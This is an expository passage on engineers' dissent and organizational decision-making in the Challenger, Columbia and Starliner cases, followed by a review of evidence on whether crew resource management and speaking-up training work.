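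Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), fitted a curve to these data to estimate the risk at lower temperatures. They used logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds of damage changes by a fixed amount with each degree. If *p* is the chance that any one of the six primary field-joint rings suffers damage, and *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their fit is

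log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × *t*

At 31°F the right-hand side is 5.085 − 3.584 = 1.501. The odds are therefore e^1.501, or about 4.49 to 1, and

*p* = 4.49 / 5.49 ≈ 0.82

| Temperature | Chance of damage to each ring | Expected number damaged, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 70°F | 5% | 0.3 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 |

No earlier flight had more than two damaged rings, and the fitted curve predicts about five for Challenger. However, 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any previous launch, and nobody could know whether the curve held at that temperature. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of damage runs from 16 to 99 percent, or from one damaged ring to all six, and a range that wide is a reason to delay a launch.

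Every damaged joint up to then had held, so damage to an O-ring would not necessarily destroy the shuttle. Dalal and colleagues estimated at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with at least 2 percent at 60°F. If the true figure at 31°F was close to 13 percent, Challenger was likely to survive the launch. Had it survived, Boisjoly's warning would have looked like a false alarm, and his managers would have had another reason to discount the next one.

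### Were the engineers' charts to blame?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had the right theory but presented it so badly that they failed to stop the launch. They sent NASA 13 charts, and none of them plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. They discussed blow-by on just two flights, one cold and one warm, and the warm one gave their opponents a counterexample. Tufte drew the missing graph, scoring each flight by how severe its damage was, and claimed that nobody who saw it would have dared to launch.

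Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly himself, replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation*. They made three main objections:

- The engineers did not have the launch temperatures for all the flights, although they had tried to get them.
- Tufte's graph mixes the temperature of the O-rings with that of the air, which could differ by more than ten degrees.
- His damage score adds erosion, heating and blow-by together, when what frightened the engineers was that a cold ring might not seal at all.

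The third objection is the strongest. On the 53°F flight, black grease covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around two joints, while on the 75°F flight the grease was light gray and covered arcs of 30 to 40 degrees. Boisjoly was arguing about how close each joint had come to failing, which a count of damaged rings does not measure. So the warm flight was a weaker counterexample than Tufte suggested.

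The missing temperatures are a better excuse for the engineers than for their organizations. The Commission later assembled the complete list, and anyone at NASA or Thiokol with access to the launch records could have compiled it during the year after the first cold flight. The Commission found that neither organization had done the analysis.

It also seems doubtful that any graph would have been as decisive as Tufte claims, because some of the evidence pointed the other way. Robison and colleagues report that in four motors test-fired on the ground, the rings had sealed at 47 to 50°F. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds even at 75°F, a temperature at which shuttles had flown safely. NASA's managers could have raised either point against the scatterplot. The graph might have had more effect on Lund, who already leaned against launching and was looking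 for solid evidence to support that position.

### From showing it is safe to showing it is unsafe

Lund candidly told the Commission why he changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its motors were ready to fly, but that evening he found himself trying to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. He said he realized only days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly reported the same impression. The Commission saw a similar reversal over the ice. A vice president at Rockwell had told NASA that the company could not prove the launch was safe. NASA normally asked for that proof, but it now appeared to want proof that the launch was unsafe.

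The effect is easiest to see when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NASA will accept a 1 percent chance of losing the shuttle, and that the data are consistent with any risk from 0.1 to 15 percent. If the engineers have to show that the risk is below 1 percent, they can't, and the shuttle stays on the ground. If they have to show that it is above 1 percent, they can't do that either, and the shuttle flies. With the same evidence and the same accepted risk, the launch decision depends entirely on what the engineers have to prove.

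A reversed burden of proof is especially hard to meet when nobody has tested the hazard. Boisjoly had less data for colder temperatures, so a colder forecast weakened his case. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, suggested to him that he could not have proved that the seals would fail, since five of them did not. The customer openly enforced a demand for numbers much like the unspoken rule that Detert and Edmondson found in offices, that nobody should raise a problem without solid data.

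Not everyone on the call thought the burden of proof had shifted. Robison and colleagues quote Russell as saying that the call seemed to him much like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy testified that the questioning was typical of such discussions. But it is hard to see how a normal review could have approved the booster, because nobody had shown that the joint would seal at 31°F, and Thiokol admitted in its final message that the data were inconclusive.

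### Gamble or habit

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's broader finding was that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Many people inferred from this that the managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

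There is some evidence for this. Mulloy complained about having to wait until April, and he knew about the launch constraint because he had imposed it. Thiokol had reason to fear for its contract, as Boisjoly had pointed out in another memo in July 1985. The managers also knew of a strong objection and did not report it to the people who would decide whether to launch.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the archives and rejected the idea of a gamble in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find managers breaking rules, but concluded that they had mostly followed them. Even a waiver was a formal step at NASA and needed a documented technical reason. Engineers and managers together had examined each case of damage, found a reason why it was tolerable, and flown again. After each successful flight, the next case of damage looked more ordinary. Vaughan called this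 the *normalization of deviance*, in which people come to accept a known departure from the design as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster.

The flight records fit her account well. Damage that the designers had thought impossible became acceptable up to 0.090 inches, and flights continued after a ring had eroded by nearly twice that. Aldrich testified that the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so his office received no anomaly reports about it, only brief mentions in some readiness reviews. The engineers who objected in January had also taken part in accepting the damage. Boisjoly told the Commission that test data had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

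It is also hard to see why anyone would knowingly take such a risk. Thiokol's first suggestion that evening would have delayed the launch by only a few hours, and Hardy said that nobody in their right mind would accept more risk to save so little time. This argument is weaker for Lund's later recommendation, because a 53°F limit could have held up launches for much of the winter.

Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex technologies, disagreed with Vaughan in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. He thought she had used culture to explain what was an exercise of power, since engineers had objected and people with authority over them had overruled them. The Commission's report also contains evidence against the claim that people followed the rules. NASA required its managers to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and nobody reported this one.

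Vaughan's explanation works best for 1981 to 1985, when nearly everyone involved came to accept the O-ring erosion. It works less well for the night before the launch, because Thiokol's engineers had not come to see a launch below 53°F as normal, and they said so. Pressure from an important customer seems to matter more that night. Managers need not have knowingly gambled, because those who want to please a customer can sincerely persuade themselves that the data allow a launch.

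If the managers were gambling, the remedy is to punish or replace them, but if they were careful people who had drifted into accepting the damage, their replacements would probably do the same. This question came up when NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

### Boisjoly and McDonald afterwards

Boisjoly wrote in his notebook that night that he hoped the launch would not end in catastrophe. Within days of the accident, people were praising and condemning him and McDonald for telling the truth, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering trade publication.

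After Boisjoly and McDonald testified, Thiokol reduced their responsibilities. Some of Boisjoly's colleagues and neighbors shunned him. He went on leave in the summer of 1986, suffering from the strain, and never returned to the company. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility, and he spent much of the rest of his life lecturing on engineering ethics. McDonald stayed at Thiokol. Members of Congress protested his treatment, and the company put him in charge of redesigning the booster joint. The shuttle flew with the new joint in September 1988.

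## Columbia and Starliner: dissent at NASA after Challenger

A piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after liftoff on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. It made a hole in the heat shield along the wing's front edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminum structure. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. During the flight, NASA and contractor staff had asked three times for photographs of the wing but never got them.

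Investigators for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews. The emails, logs and meeting transcripts from Columbia's flight are a more reliable record than the memories of the Challenger witnesses, because they date from before anyone knew how the flight would end.

### The foam strike

Foam had hit shuttles before. Two flights earlier, a piece had dented a cover on one of the boosters. NASA reviewed the strike and let the next shuttle fly, arguing that foam had never endangered a shuttle. This was a case of normalization of deviance. Linda Ham, who chaired Columbia's mission management team, had attended that review. On 21 January she emailed her boss that the argument "was lousy then and still is". The Board concluded that she was thinking mainly of the next launch, which NASA would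 have to delay if the argument was unsound.

A photo analysis group spotted the foam strike on 17 January, but none of its cameras gave a clear view of the impact. That afternoon, before anyone had analyzed the strike, senior managers agreed that the issue could wait until after a holiday weekend. Boeing engineers worked through the weekend anyway. One of their two estimates put the foam at about 20 by 16 by 6 inches, and they calculated that it hit the wing at around 500 miles per hour.

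They then used Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. It predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, which could let the heat of re-entry burn through the wing. The engineers discounted this because Crater usually overestimated damage and did not account for the stronger bottom layer of each tile. However, earlier tests of Crater had used only debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger.

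The wing's front edge was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. A formula based on tests with ice suggested that debris would penetrate it at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one of the engineers' scenarios, the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees. They reasoned that foam is less dense than ice, so the edge could probably withstand an impact at up to 21 degrees, which was just enough to rule out penetration in that scenario. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the edge any further. They concentrated on the tiles, although the foam had hit the edge.

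### Three requests for photographs

To judge the damage, the engineers needed to know where the foam had struck. The US military might have been able to photograph the wing from the ground or from a satellite, and three people separately asked for its help.

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the photo analysis group | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Hale phoned a military contact on 22 January, and Ham stopped the request |
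| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin phoned a military office to ask what a request would involve, and Ham stopped it |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield | Paul Shack, manager of the shuttle engineering office | Shack told him the next day that the program was not asking for outside help |

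Rocha co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, the NASA and contractor engineers analyzing the strike. On 19 January he had emailed a manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, and got no answer. Two days later the whole team agreed that it needed photographs, and Rocha wrote to Shack. He warned that without them the analysts' answers could range from acceptable to "horrible", then asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

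He sent this request to his own engineering managers, not through the group running the mission. The team chose this route largely because the mission's managers had not taken part in the team's work. According to the Board, shuttle managers therefore saw the request as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

On the morning of 22 January the military began working out how it could photograph Columbia. Austin told Ham about the calls he and Hale had made. She then phoned several managers to ask who had a "requirement" for photographs, and none said they did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. A NASA liaison officer cancelled the request at 8:30 a.m., within 90 minutes of when it was made. Ham also worried that turning the shuttle to show the wing would interrupt the crew's experiments.

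The team's members took the cancellation as the answer to their request, although Ham was responding partly to the other two requests. A manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek photographs only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. The engineers needed photographs to show how bad the damage was, but they had to show it was bad before NASA would seek any. As in the Challenger teleconference, the burden of proof had shifted to the people who were worried.

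A request for information should have to meet a much lower standard than a recommendation to cancel a launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2 percent chance that the foam has done fatal damage, a 50 percent chance that photographs would reveal it, and a 50 percent chance that NASA could then save the crew. The chance that the photographs save seven lives is

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005

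or one in 200, at the price of some interrupted experiments. An engineer who is 98 percent sure that the shuttle is safe should still ask for the photographs, and a manager who agrees with that engineer should still approve them.

### The email Rocha did not send

After Shack's reply, Rocha drafted an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He wrote that the damage could present "potentially grave hazards" and cited the NASA safety posters that said, "If it's not safe, say so". He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command and had already raised the matter with Shack.

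The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue photographs through her own department. Rocha declined because he saw little chance (*p* in the decision rule) that the team could change the managers' minds without definitive data. Other team members told investigators that people who raised contrary views about shuttle safety risked ridicule from colleagues and managers (*C* in the rule). Conte raised the matter with a flight director anyway. He checked with a colleague and wrote back that it was "a dead issue".

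On 23 January, mission control emailed the crew about the strike in case a reporter asked about it, and wrote that it was otherwise "not even worth mentioning".

### The meeting on 24 January

At 7 a.m. the next day, the Debris Assessment Team presented its analysis to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the mission. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The team stressed that it did not know exactly where the foam had hit and that it had used Crater far outside its tested range. But it concluded that the analysis did not show a danger to the flight. The team had considered including a slide asking for photographs but dropped the idea.

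An hour later McCormack summarized this for Ham's team without the charts. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the foam and where it had struck, but that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. Ham asked whether that meant no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace after landing, and he said it did. When he added that there could be significant tile damage, she asked what he meant, and he said a large piece might be missing. She asked, "It would be a turnaround issue only?", meaning a repair between flights, and he agreed.

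Pandolfo and colleagues would probably count this as questioning, one of their forms of good listening. But most of Ham's questions contained a reassuring answer for McCormack to confirm, and nobody at the meeting asked a technical question. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom the managers trusted, then said he saw no danger. Some people listening by phone could not hear him. The official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

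By then even the worried engineers were partly convinced that the shuttle was safe. On 26 January, after talking to two Boeing analysts, Rocha wrote to his managers that the last of the team's scenarios posed no danger to the flight. The next day a manager asked him and several other engineers whether they agreed that the shuttle was safe. All of them said yes, though most still wanted photographs.

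Two landing gear specialists kept looking into a narrower worry, that heat might burst the tires. One of them, Bob Daugherty, arranged simulations of a landing with two flat tires. He sent the favorable results to a wide group, including Rocha, but shared the worst ones only with his managers and a few colleagues. On 28 January he asked his correspondent whether people were just "crossing their fingers and hoping for the best".

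### How Columbia differed from Challenger

Thiokol's engineers had recommended against launching, and managers overruled them. Columbia's engineers only asked for photographs, which sounds more like a technical preference than a warning, and their own analysis supported the managers. Their evidence was also weaker. Boisjoly had photographs of blackened grease from an earlier cold launch, while Rocha had a blurry film and a formula that nobody had tested on debris as large as the foam that hit Columbia.

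Ham has said publicly that she did not know the Debris Assessment Team wanted photographs. This may well be true, since she heard only reports of unofficial phone calls. But she knew that foam could be dangerous. On 22 January she asked whether NASA could say that foam would never do serious damage, and Austin answered "NO", naming the carbon panels on the wing among the vulnerable parts. The Board found that managers' claims not to have heard the engineers' concerns were "due in part to their not asking or listening".

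Ham had also said on 21 January that there was not much anyone could do about damage in orbit, but nobody had checked this. The Board later asked NASA to study whether it could have saved the crew. By working around the clock, NASA could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready to launch by 10 February, and Columbia's crew could have survived until the 15th by resting to reduce the carbon dioxide they breathed out. The Board called this rescue challenging but feasible if managers had known about the damage before 22 January, the day Ham stopped the request for images.

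### What NASA changed

The Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organization at NASA after Challenger, but found safety staff who attended the meetings about the foam and did not challenge anyone. When asked about photographs, NASA's most senior safety official had deferred to the shuttle's managers.

The Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority. Until then, the managers responsible for a program's budget and schedule could also waive its technical requirements. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, for safety and for crew health. They have a separate chain of command and are funded from outside the program they oversee, and a program needs their agreement to depart from a technical requirement. In 2003 NASA also set up the Engineering and Safety Center, which runs its own tests and analyses of difficult problems. Any employee can bring it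 a concern, so an engineer in Rocha's position could now go to someone other than his own managers.

The third reform was a formal dissent process, which NASA sets out in its rules for managing spaceflight programs, NPR 7120.5. Someone who disagrees with a decision can either accept it and support it or register a formal dissent. A dissent then moves upward as follows:

1. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, where they differ and why, and what each recommends.
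2. They send this to the next level of management, in both the program and the technical chain if both are involved, and notify the level above that. If time is short, they can present the case orally and write it up afterward.
3. The managers at that level decide, record the decision and give it to the dissenter.
4. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the head of NASA.

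The second step addresses what went wrong the night before Challenger's launch, when Mulloy's level of management settled the O-ring dispute without telling the launch officials above it. It is less certain that the process would have helped with Columbia. Rocha would have had to treat a secondhand message that the program was "not requesting" photographs as a decision he could contest, and put his name to a dispute with his superiors, which he had avoided doing by email.

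### The Starliner test flight

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. After the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to build capsules, so that if one was grounded it could still use the other. SpaceX first carried a crew in 2020. Starliner launched with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on 5 June 2024, for a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered four of them, and Starliner docked.

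NASA and Boeing then spent the summer debating whether the astronauts should return in Starliner. According to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?*, NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said during the debate that he was focused on "combating organizational silence", even if that meant moving slowly. There were rumors of formal dissents, but officials said there was not yet a decision to dissent from. On 24 August NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty, a decision officials described as unanimous. It landed safely two weeks later, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

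In February 2025 NASA commissioned an independent investigation. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) describes the 311-page report. The investigators finished it in November 2025, and NASA released a redacted version on 19 February 2026. Jared Isaacman, who had become NASA's administrator in December 2025, said the most troubling failures were in decision-making and leadership.

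The investigators interviewed 66 people about how the organizations had worked together. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes many of the findings:

- Some interviewees thought that strong personalities at Boeing and in NASA's crew program presented data too optimistically, as if they were lobbying. This discouraged dissent and added to distrust. One person compared arguing the opposite case to "pushing a rock uphill".
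- Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe.
- The mission management meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return. Technical teams also said they had too little time to study the data, which made the meetings unproductive.
- Several people brought up unprofessional behavior without being asked. One said, "There was yelling in meetings."

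Steve Stich, who managed the crew program, had said in September 2024 that he would not call it "a yelling screaming kind of meeting". The two accounts may describe different periods, since investigators heard most about contentious meetings early in the mission. Roulette, reporting for Reuters, quotes another official as saying there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". NASA had had a written procedure for resolving conflicts for years, but it may have been little help if the official meant disputes between NASA and Boeing, which have separate chains of command.

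The investigators also found that tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualified limits. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights, but NASA accepted the risk and put a crew on board without resolving the problem. The investigators named three root causes: NASA's hands-off approach early in the program, inadequate systems engineering at Boeing, and a culture in the crew program of accepting more risk in order to have two working capsules. Because the launch date kept slipping a little at a time, the program spent 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight within six months of a planned launch.

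### The mishap classification and what followed

On the investigators' recommendation, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia. A mishap qualifies if it costs at least $2 million, destroys a crewed craft or involves an unexpected loss of controlled flight. Isaacman said Starliner had exceeded the cost threshold by a factor of 100, which would be about $200 million. He added that he did not mean to compare the flight to the shuttle accidents.

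The classification matters for dissent because it affects who is in charge. *We failed them* reports that NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that reviews the agency's safety, argued that NASA should have declared a mishap or a serious close call soon after Starliner docked. Declaring either would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Instead, the program that wanted Starliner to succeed led the debate about whether it was safe, and many staff came to believe the only aim was to find a way to bring the crew home in it.

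Michigan Public (2026) reported that the investigators made 61 recommendations. Isaacman promised "leadership accountability" and said that no crew would fly on Starliner until NASA and Boeing understood and corrected the technical causes. Boeing said it had already made "significant cultural changes".

Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reports that, as of 28 September 2026, Boeing had changed the service module to keep the thrusters cooler, and NASA planned to test this on an uncrewed flight to the station. Boeing would then modify the thruster valves and install new thrusters and batteries in the crew module. NASA hoped to fly astronauts again by 2028. Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026) reports that by late October Boeing had fully assembled the capsule for the uncrewed flight, which was scheduled to launch in January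 2027. The specific changes announced in September were all to hardware. It is harder to tell from outside whether meetings at NASA have improved.

### Did the reforms work?

The investigators' findings suggest that, two decades after Columbia, people at NASA again felt they had to prove a spacecraft unsafe and found it hard to argue against a program's managers. The agency had also flown a crew despite knowing about a thruster problem it had not solved.

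On the other hand, people did argue for weeks, and the crew did not fly home in a capsule that many of those people distrusted. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said that other parts of NASA had not agreed with the program. Engineers' doubts had barely reached the people in charge in 2003, but they dominated the discussion in 2024, and NASA accepted the embarrassment of bringing its astronauts home on a competitor's craft.

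Each reading seems right about a different decision. Dissent appears to have worked in the decision about Starliner's return, though it was very hard on the people involved. It did not stop NASA from launching with the thruster problem, but it is unclear from the published findings whether anyone objected strongly at the time.

The return was also an easier test than Columbia. Controllers saw the thrusters fail, the capsule could stay docked for months, and SpaceX could bring the crew home instead. Ham's team couldn't see the hole, had only a few days to act, and had no obvious way to rescue the crew. The better outcome in 2024 therefore can't be credited to the reforms alone. If officials were right that there was first no decision to dissent from and then a unanimous one, nobody had to use the formal process to take the dispute up the hierarchy.

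### Hindsight

Inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong, and knowing the outcome changes how investigators see the evidence. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war. Those who had been told how it ended judged that ending more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. An investigator who reads Rocha's unsent email after the accident has the same difficulty setting the outcome aside. The Board counted eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, including a failure to ask an astronaut for more of his video, but few people would have recognized these as opportunities before the accident.

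As with the cockpit transcripts, there are also no uneventful flights for comparison. Engineers at NASA probably left emails unsent and managers probably ignored requests on many of the 112 earlier shuttle flights, but nobody searched the emails from those flights. The rescue study is limited because NASA assumed that the photographs would be inconclusive, that a spacewalk would then find the hole, and that managers would risk a second crew on a shuttle with the same foam problem. Even if managers had approved the photographs, a rescue would have depended on several later decisions.

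Inquiries are much better at establishing what people knew and whom they told. The Board could show from dated emails that three requests existed, and that Ham asked who wanted the photographs but never asked the team analyzing the damage. These facts would be the same if Columbia had landed safely.

Starliner shows how an outcome can mislead in either direction. Just after the landing, *Whither Starliner?* reported that none of the problems on the way down would have prevented a safe return with astronauts on board, which made the decision to keep them off look overcautious. The investigators later emphasized that a thruster in the crew module had failed during the descent, leaving only one that could do the same job. If that one had failed too, any crew would have died. Whether the dissenters were right depends on the risk in August 2024, and a single safe landing reveals very little about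 that.

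## Trials of training: does teaching people to speak up work?

Organizations that want people to speak up usually start by training them. Unlike an accident inquiry, a trial of training lets researchers compare people who took a course with similar people who did not, and decide what counts as success before they know the result. Courses tend to make people more favorable to speaking up. They change behavior less consistently, and there is very little evidence that they prevent accidents or deaths.

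### How crew resource management developed

*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) traces American CRM to a 1979 NASA workshop. Researchers there presented evidence that the human errors behind most airline crashes were failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. Many of the airlines that attended committed to developing courses. United, whose Flight 173 had run out of fuel in 1978, began the first comprehensive program in 1981.

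The consultants who helped United had previously trained corporate managers. Pilots attended an intensive seminar and diagnosed their own management style. Early courses of this kind aimed to correct individuals, above all authoritarian captains and unassertive juniors, but included little advice on how to behave in a cockpit. Many exercises had nothing to do with flying, such as "Lost on the Moon", a popular game in which participants ranked the supplies they would need to survive. Some pilots dismissed the courses as "charm school". Some programs also included complete simulated flights, in which crews could practice without risking their jobs.

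By the mid-1980s the emphasis of the training had moved from the captain's personality to the crew as a team, and its name had changed from "cockpit resource management" to "crew resource management" (CRM). Delta's course covered how to brief a crew, keep track of the situation, handle stress and break a chain of errors. In the 1990s airlines extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff. Some airlines also added specific CRM behaviors to their checklists.

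Helmreich and colleagues thought the original purpose of CRM, reducing errors, had been lost. When they asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was that it was training to make people work together better, and didn't mention errors. They proposed teaching it as error management. Everyone makes mistakes, so a crew needs ways to avoid them, catch them before they take effect, and limit the damage from the rest. If a pilot enters a wrong position in the flight computer, a colleague may catch it by cross-checking the entry, or later by noticing that the aircraft is off course. This approach may also make a correction less insulting, because the captain can take a first officer's correction as a routine check rather than a comment on his leadership.

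### Scripts for a second warning

Many courses also teach a fixed script for escalating a concern. Guttman, in *Video Transcript: The Two Challenge Rule*, traces one of these scripts to the army's aviation manual. A crew member who sees an unsafe action calls it out, then does so again if there is no response. If there is still no response, the crew member may take over the other person's critical duties.

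Hospitals teach a different version. *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), tells staff to voice a concern at least twice if it gets no response. If the outcome is still unacceptable, they should go to a supervisor and then up the chain of command. The person they challenge must acknowledge the concern. Any team member who discovers an essential safety breach may also "stop the line", halting work at once until someone resolves the problem.

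The army version of the rule applies only when a challenge gets no answer. The captain of Air Florida Flight 90 answered his first officer's objection, though wrongly, so the rule as Guttman describes it might not have applied. AHRQ's version also covers unsatisfactory answers, but finding a supervisor takes time, and in the Bromiley case the most senior people were already in the room. The nurses' only real option under AHRQ's rule would have been to stop the line, which takes more courage than giving a second warning.

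The other common script is CUS. In AHRQ's *Tool: CUS*, the speaker first says that they are concerned, then says why they are uncomfortable and, if that does not resolve the conflict, says that there is a safety issue. If nobody acknowledges the issue, the speaker should notify a supervisor. In a demonstration on a labor ward, a nurse says she is concerned and gives the patient's vital signs. She then says she is uncomfortable with the pattern of drops in the baby's heart rate, and finally that the patient's safety is at risk.

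A script like this should help people who know what is wrong but can't find the words, as the Bromiley nurses said of themselves. But it doesn't tell them what to ask for. "This is a safety issue" names no action, so it is still a hint by Fischer and Orasanu's definition. AHRQ compares the phrases to the word "danger" on a sign, which works if everyone on the team has learned what it means, but a consultant who has never taken the course may think the speaker is only anxious.

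### Evidence from airlines

Researchers often judge training at four levels: whether people liked it, whether they learned from it, whether they behave differently, and whether the organization gets better results. Salas and colleagues used these levels in *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) to review 28 published accounts of CRM training in aviation and other industries. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the results for learning and behavior were mixed, and the reviewers could not tell whether the training had made anyone safer. Two years later, O'Connor and colleagues statistically pooled the results of CRM evaluations and found clearer improvements in attitudes and behavior, but they also had little evidence about accidents.

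Helmreich and colleagues point out that a crew that coordinates well in a graded simulator session may not do so on an ordinary flight. They preferred line audits, in which observers watch normal flights and the crew faces no penalty for what they see. The audits showed that crew resource management training changed behavior when it included simulator practice and regular refreshers, but many pilots still ignored its advice on using automation.

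A small group of pilots at every airline rejected CRM altogether. Their colleagues called them "Cowboys" or, in Australia, "Drongos". Remedial training had little effect on them. This is a serious limitation, because one captain who won't listen can cancel out the training of every first officer who flies with him, even when the airline's average scores are good.

Helmreich and colleagues surveyed pilots several years after their first CRM course and found that acceptance of its basic ideas had also slipped, even among those who had taken refreshers. The researchers suspected that managers were not backing the training and that the senior pilots who evaluate crews were not reinforcing it.

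Fewer accidents would seem the obvious proof that CRM works, but airline accidents are too rare to provide it. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and has, on average, one serious accident per two million flights. It can expect 2.5 accidents in ten years. If training halves the risk, it can expect 1.25. Assuming that accidents happen independently, the chance of having no more than one in the decade is

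- 29 percent if the training does nothing
- 64 percent if it halves the risk

An airline that had one accident in those ten years would therefore have only weak evidence that its course worked. Combining data from many airlines gives larger numbers, but their courses differ, and aircraft and instruments improved over the same period. For the same reason, the changes in cockpit listening after 1981 can't confidently be credited to CRM.

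### Trials with clinicians

Clinical researchers have an easier task because they can stage the same hazard for people who have and have not taken a course. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) reviewed 14 health care programs in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions to improve psychological safety* and compared two similar trials with anesthesiologists that had different results.

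Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught anesthesia residents the two-challenge rule between two simulated cases, and the residents challenged others better in the second case. The residents had been told to expect chances to practice speaking up, and their scores were still much lower than the researchers had hoped. The study had no separate control group, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second turn in the simulator.

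*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* reports a trial by Raemer and colleagues with 71 practicing anesthesiologists in Boston. Half took a 50-minute workshop before a simulated operation, and half took it afterward. According to the trial's registration, Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, the workshop included conversational techniques, a speaking-up script and role-play. The comparison group had a lesson on cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) instead. During the operation, a surgeon fell asleep, a nurse switched on a speakerphone inappropriately, and a fellow anesthesiologist ordered the wrong treatment for an air bubble in the patient's bloodstream. The workshop made no significant difference to how participants responded to any of these events. Only a quarter of participants spoke up to the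 fellow anesthesiologist.

Other trials suggest that trainees benefit from specific instruction in speaking up. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) compared residents who had learned how to challenge a supervisor with residents who had taken only general teamwork training. Those who had learned to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency. Weiss and colleagues found that anesthesia nurses and residents spoke up more after assertiveness training than after a course on effective teamwork.

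The fourth trial in the table below took place with respiratory therapy students at two technical institutes in Alberta. All had classroom teaching that included CUS. A randomly chosen half also worked through an on-screen case in which they had to use CUS to persuade a doctor to treat a patient properly. About two weeks later, each student faced an anesthetist who would not stop trying to intubate. To succeed, the student had to make three explicit, direct challenges. About six months after the training, the students faced the sterility scenario, in which they watched a doctor retrieve a line from the garbage.

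| | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pian-Smith and colleagues | Anesthesia residents | Before and after learning the two-challenge rule | Speaking up improved |
| Raemer and colleagues | 71 practicing anesthesiologists | Speaking-up workshop or CPR lesson | No significant difference in any of three events |
| Friedman and colleagues | Anesthesia residents | Training in challenging or general teamwork training | Better performance after training in challenging |
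| Alberta trial | 50 respiratory therapy students | On-screen case added to classes, or classes alone | 78% against 70% succeeded (*p* = 0.53); 56% in both groups at six months |

Two of these trials found no benefit, but neither was large enough to rule one out. If a quarter of untrained anesthesiologists speak up to a colleague, a trial with about 35 people in each group can reliably detect a rise to nearly 60 percent. It would usually miss a rise to 40 percent, which would still be a worthwhile gain from a 50-minute workshop. In Alberta, the eight-point difference at two weeks is compatible with a true effect between a loss of about 16 points and a gain of about 32.

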